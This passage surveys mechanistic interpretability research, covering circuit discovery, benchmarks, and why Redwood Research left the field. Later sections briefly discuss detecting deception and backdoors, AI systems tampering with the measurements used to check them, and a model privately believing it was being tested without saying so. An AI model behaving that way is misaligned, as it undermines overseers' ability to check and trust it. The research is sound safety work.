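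However, removing either circuit reduced the network's accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained, so the two are not independent backups. Either the few shared edges matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes. The overlap also depends on how much of the behavior a circuit must reproduce. With another search method, circuits trained only to do the task overlapped by as little as 6%, while those trained to match the model's full output distribution overlapped by at least 34%.

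Circuits with different edges can still share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by circuits for most token-frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in four of their five models. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

Changing the sentence has a larger effect than changing how common its tokens are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept the task the same but varied features such as the number of people and the syntax. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Results also depend on the circuit's level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits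 for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

Some of the variation comes from the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeated searches on 100 random resamples of the same data. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either, below the 80% that the paper tentatively proposes as the minimum for a stable circuit. But these circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs, so the result is better evidence of unreliable searches than of many equally good circuits.

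### Whether scores survive a different ablation

Circuits are usually scored by how closely their output distribution matches the model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see how often this score favored the one that reproduced the model's behavior less well on new prompts. On a task that requires completing a year with a later one, the score favored the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when it was computed by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt, and in 53.4% when it was computed by replacing them with zeros. Part of that increase may reflect a mismatch between the score and the behavior test, which always used activations from other prompts.

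The problem remained when both tests used the same kind of replacement. When circuits from four automated methods were compared in pairs, the worse circuit got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, although the average difference in those pairs was less than two percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when the rest of the network is altered. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the original signals from outside the circuit gave the better circuit the better score.

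*Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from altered prompts to build circuits for completing Python documentation. Replacing these with average activations reduced circuits in two models to zero accuracy, while one in a third model still reached 92%.

A circuit can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favor of the right answer, while one of 189 heads exceeded the model's full margin. For one kind of label, the intact model's margin was 1.14. The 189-head circuit's margin was 1.26 when the other heads received activations from other inputs and 1.62 when they received averages. These results show that the circuit can do the task, but not that it reproduces the model's behavior.

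### Automated discovery on benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, the main benchmark for automated searches, with four tasks and a private test set. One of its measures is the gap between a circuit's preference for the right answer and the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A perfect method scores 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

The best method on average uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, instead of running a separate experiment for each. It scored 0.04 or better on indirect objects and arithmetic, but 0.22 on the harder of two sets of school science questions. Patching each edge exactly scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 but 0.49 on the same task in the newer Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have done worse because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because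 it tests edges separately, when patching them together can have a different effect.

In a 2025 competition based on MIB, three teams entered eight methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding edges whose effect changes sign when the data are resampled. The gains on the indirect-object task were small because existing methods already scored close to zero, leaving little room for improvement.

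One entry, *IPE* by Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), searched for whole paths from input to output, as path patching does, rather than single edges. It scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2, among the best results, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. They suspect that their search covered too few of the larger model's paths. In GPT-2, removing paths instead of replacing their contents with those from a counterfactual input gave a much worse score of 0.28.

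MIB also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, giving them a ground truth that the GPT-2 studies lacked. They scored each method on how well it ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best gradient method scored 0.81. Exact edge patching, which had been among the best methods at reproducing GPT-2's behavior, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings.

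## Why Redwood moved away from mechanistic interpretability

Redwood Research took up mechanistic interpretability in late 2021 and began to abandon it about a year later. Two of its researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, explained why in a podcast that Redwood released in January 2026. They had concluded that the available explanations of language models left out too much, and that simpler methods usually served the same practical goals. Several researchers who stayed in the field accept much of the criticism that the explanations are incomplete, but disagree with Shlegeris and Greenblatt about what follows from it.

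### From early optimism to the doubts of December 2022

Redwood's first project, in 2021, tried to make a classifier robust to inputs designed to fool it. Late that year, Redwood divided its research between this work and interpretability. Anthropic, an AI company, had shared the unpublished research that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Shlegeris thought the field was promising. He also thought it suited him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. By June 2022, when he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he was Redwood's chief technology officer and led its interpretability research.

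Shlegeris urged Redwood's researchers to find the biggest circuit ever, and they found the indirect-object circuit. They then developed causal scrubbing, which Redwood used to score explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. The standard account of induction recovered about a third of the loss. Shlegeris remembers the scores as "pretty unimpressive", and they surprised the team, which had believed that some of these explanations were good.

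A few months after Redwood released the method, one of its developers wrote that a score of 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation. The actual scores were much lower, and the developer did not know whether explanations with such scores were good enough for safety work or so incomplete as to be nearly useless.

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022, it said it still expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work. That same month, it was running a training program in mechanistic interpretability. Shlegeris spent a week-long break in the program asking himself whether the research made sense, and became much more pessimistic. Greenblatt recalls that they had already lost much of their optimism before the program started.

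The path patching paper appeared four months later, in April 2023, so it did not cause these doubts. In a January 2024 review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote that the method's negative results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability. The path patching results were consistent with that decision. The standard account of induction scored 28.2%, and the researchers had to revise it repeatedly to reach 73.5%.

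Some of the people involved continued interpretability work elsewhere. Goldowsky-Dill, for example, did so at Apollo Research, another AI safety organization, where he contributed to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

### How small models choose between "is" and "was"

Greenblatt's pessimism came partly from a study that Redwood left mostly unpublished. He wanted to know how models with two to four layers compute whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He picked this behavior because it accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, whereas researchers often pick behaviors that look easy to explain.

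Greenblatt rewrote the model as a sum of terms. First-order terms describe how individual words affect the prediction, and higher-order terms describe the effects of words in combination. For example, a first-order term might make "was" more likely wherever "yesterday" appears, while a second-order term might weaken that effect if "today" appears too. Greenblatt looked for terms he could simplify or drop, and read a great deal of web text to work out what the rest did. The number of calculations grew quickly with each order. He made the most progress on custom models built from polynomials, which are easier to break into such terms.

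He found a large collection of heuristics. The model added up evidence from individual words, subtracted a correction for combinations of words, and then made further corrections. It attended slightly more to some words if they were capitalized. The MLPs contributed other effects that he could not summarize. He found no simple way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

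Greenblatt thinks that a common kind of experiment hides this complexity. A researcher changes one component, sees the expected effect, and concludes that the component explains the behavior. But the experiment shows only that the component is one of the mechanisms. Many others may contribute, and some may matter more. So he wants researchers to report what fraction of the effect their explanation covers, which path patching measures.

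Most of the study is unpublished, so other researchers can't check it, and Greenblatt says he no longer remembers all the heuristics. He also cautions that the models were small. He believes larger models make the problem easier in some ways, but mostly don't, so the results may not fully carry over. He is also not sure his decomposition was the right one. A different way of dividing up the model might have revealed a simpler pattern.

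Shlegeris doubts there is a much better explanation. In a cell, proteins are useful units of explanation because the parts of a protein are attached and interact far more with each other than with anything else. He thinks groups of activations in a neural network are not comparably separated. If so, any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic will lose a lot of information. This is a conjecture, and one study of one word choice is weak evidence for it.

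### How much an explanation has to cover

Greenblatt also says the published literature led Redwood to think researchers understood more than they did, though he allows that Redwood may not have read the papers carefully enough. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a debate about the state of the field, with induction heads as the main example. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the field against Greenblatt and Shlegeris.

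The Redwood side claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads whose behavior induction explains well. They guessed that replacing such a head with a program that did only strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the loss. Nanda replied that the original research had claimed less. It had found that the heads do induction, but hadn't shown that they do nothing else. He saw induction heads as evidence that models have real structure, since a network could have turned out to be completely incomprehensible. Both positions are compatible with the standard account's low score under path patching.

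Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99% of its performance, measured as improvement over a baseline that predicts each word from simple word frequencies. He estimated that losing just 2% of this improvement would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor. An explanation that covered 90% could therefore account only for abilities the two models share and miss whatever made GPT-4 dangerous. He said he still needed to check the numbers.

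Nanda called this a compelling point, but he did not accept the threshold. He argued that most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. Explaining those places, or even the gist of them, could be useful. He also suspected that part of the missing percentage came from the tests themselves, because replacing activations puts a network in an unusual state. But he agreed that proving a model safe by listing all its features and showing that none is deceptive would require something like 99.9%.

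His best example of a well-explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. Researchers he supervised could explain 77% of its effect on ordinary text, or 30% to 40% with a more specific account. The Redwood side did not consider 30% to 40% a complete explanation.

Shlegeris proposed a test in which researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and use the explanation to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance. Success would show that a partial explanation had captured what the small model lacked. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic about a version of it.

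In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the researcher John Wentworth suggested that the field look for small sets of variables that almost fully determine some other part of a network, which would be useful even without a complete explanation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that circuit research already tries to do this, but that circuits don't recover 99% of the loss while remaining meaningfully sparse, even for a single behavior.

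### Whether an easier method would do

In late 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt also went through the practical problems that interpretability might solve, and they could think of an easier method for most of them. Some problems seemed to require access to a model's internals, but the best first project for those usually didn't involve producing an explanation that a person could understand.

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, had suspected that this was why Redwood stopped. Richard Ngo objected in a comment that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs create possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. His objection supports funding some interpretability research, and Greenblatt agreed in the 2023 dialogue that the field was a reasonable bet for some resources. The objection is less useful to a small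 organization choosing among several kinds of research.

For example, there might be an easier way to detect deception than mechanistic interpretability. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the dialogue, suggested asking a model an innocuous question and watching for activity in neurons associated with deception. The Redwood side replied that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would probably work better and would not require anyone to interpret the neurons.

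Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, described how a probe could fail if a model represents both "this statement is true" and "humans believe this statement". If the two agree on every example that people can label, a probe trained on those examples may learn either one. A rough understanding of the model could help. Researchers could find all the features that fit the labels and trust a statement only if all of them mark it as true, or they could discard a feature that depends on the model's reasoning about people. Marks cited an earlier study of an image classifier in which researchers had a rough idea of which attention heads responded to misleading cues, such as the location of the photo. Removing those heads improved the classifier without better labels.

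Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable overall but could not imagine it leading to very ambitious applications. He worried that researchers might find 30,000 features that all looked somewhat like truth and have no clear way to choose among them. He also pointed out that researchers could train a probe first and then examine which features it depended on. Marks later worked on a method of this kind for removing misleading features from a classifier. But simply deleting certain words also worked well on the test task, which made Marks less confident that his method would work on harder tasks.

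Redwood had the same experience in the first half of 2023, when it was looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give an advantage. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, while a model was running. The researchers started with complicated methods, some based on causal scrubbing, and took too long to discover that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also worked best in another project, which created a benchmark for detecting when an AI system tampers with the measurements people use to check its work.

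These results show that the tasks didn't need a detailed explanation, but a harder task might. Newer evidence is mixed. Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were more useful when nobody knew what to look for, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models given additional training.

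### Redwood's criticism of its own work

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also blame their own decisions. Shlegeris thinks he gave too much weight to his talent for mathematical concepts, which was not the skill the research most needed. He wishes the team had acted like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting whatever was interesting. Instead, the team spent much of its time developing methods and little testing them. Greenblatt says they made many of their mistakes because they weren't very good researchers at the time. He had poor instincts about when to give up on a project, and spent too long building infrastructure for a statistical approach that he couldn't take very far.

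This makes Redwood's failure weaker evidence against the field, since a better team might have got further. But it isn't a reason to dismiss the low scores, because other groups have also found published circuits incomplete.

Shlegeris now considers Redwood's main strength to be working out what to do when an AI company is moving fast and has few resources for safety. Ambitious interpretability also made little use of that strength, because if researchers could reliably read a model's intentions, they would face few of the trade-offs that such a situation involves. He concludes that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically", and that Redwood should have thought harder about how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would require. Greenblatt calls that view pretty reasonable. Redwood later turned to AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing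 serious harm even if they are trying to.

Shlegeris believes interpretability research may still be worthwhile, though not for the reasons that first attracted him. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now takes on too few ambitious projects.

### The field's turn toward practical goals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for much more interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that testing a model's behavior can't reliably reveal deception, because a deceptive model would deceive its testers too. He expected researchers to have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

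Amodei based his optimism on recent progress. Anthropic had found in one of its models more than 30 million features, or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. It had also traced some circuits, such as one that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

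His most practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But Greenblatt said in the podcast that investigators in exercises of this kind only had to notice which features were active, and that weak tools someone could have built quickly might have done as well. He thought it very unlikely that mechanistic interpretability would solve most safety problems in the time Anthropic expected to have, and feared the company was relying on it too much.

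Nanda had lowered his ambitions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, described the change as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would now try to solve specific safety problems directly and measure its progress with experiments.

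This is close to what Greenblatt and Shlegeris had asked for in 2023, when they urged Nanda to choose useful tasks and compare interpretability with other methods. In the podcast, Greenblatt said that he and Nanda now mostly agreed, but he complained that the field as a whole had not openly said it had given up its early hope of translating entire models into understandable code. Nanda's team said so a few months after the podcast was recorded.

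Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reading a model's written reasoning is among the easiest ways to monitor it, and as this method becomes less reliable, researchers have more need to look at internals. This weakens Redwood's argument about easier methods.

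Researchers can study a model's internals without reverse-engineering them. Greenblatt suggested in the podcast that training a decoder might be more promising. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, including Marks, did something similar in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that used the method also beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.
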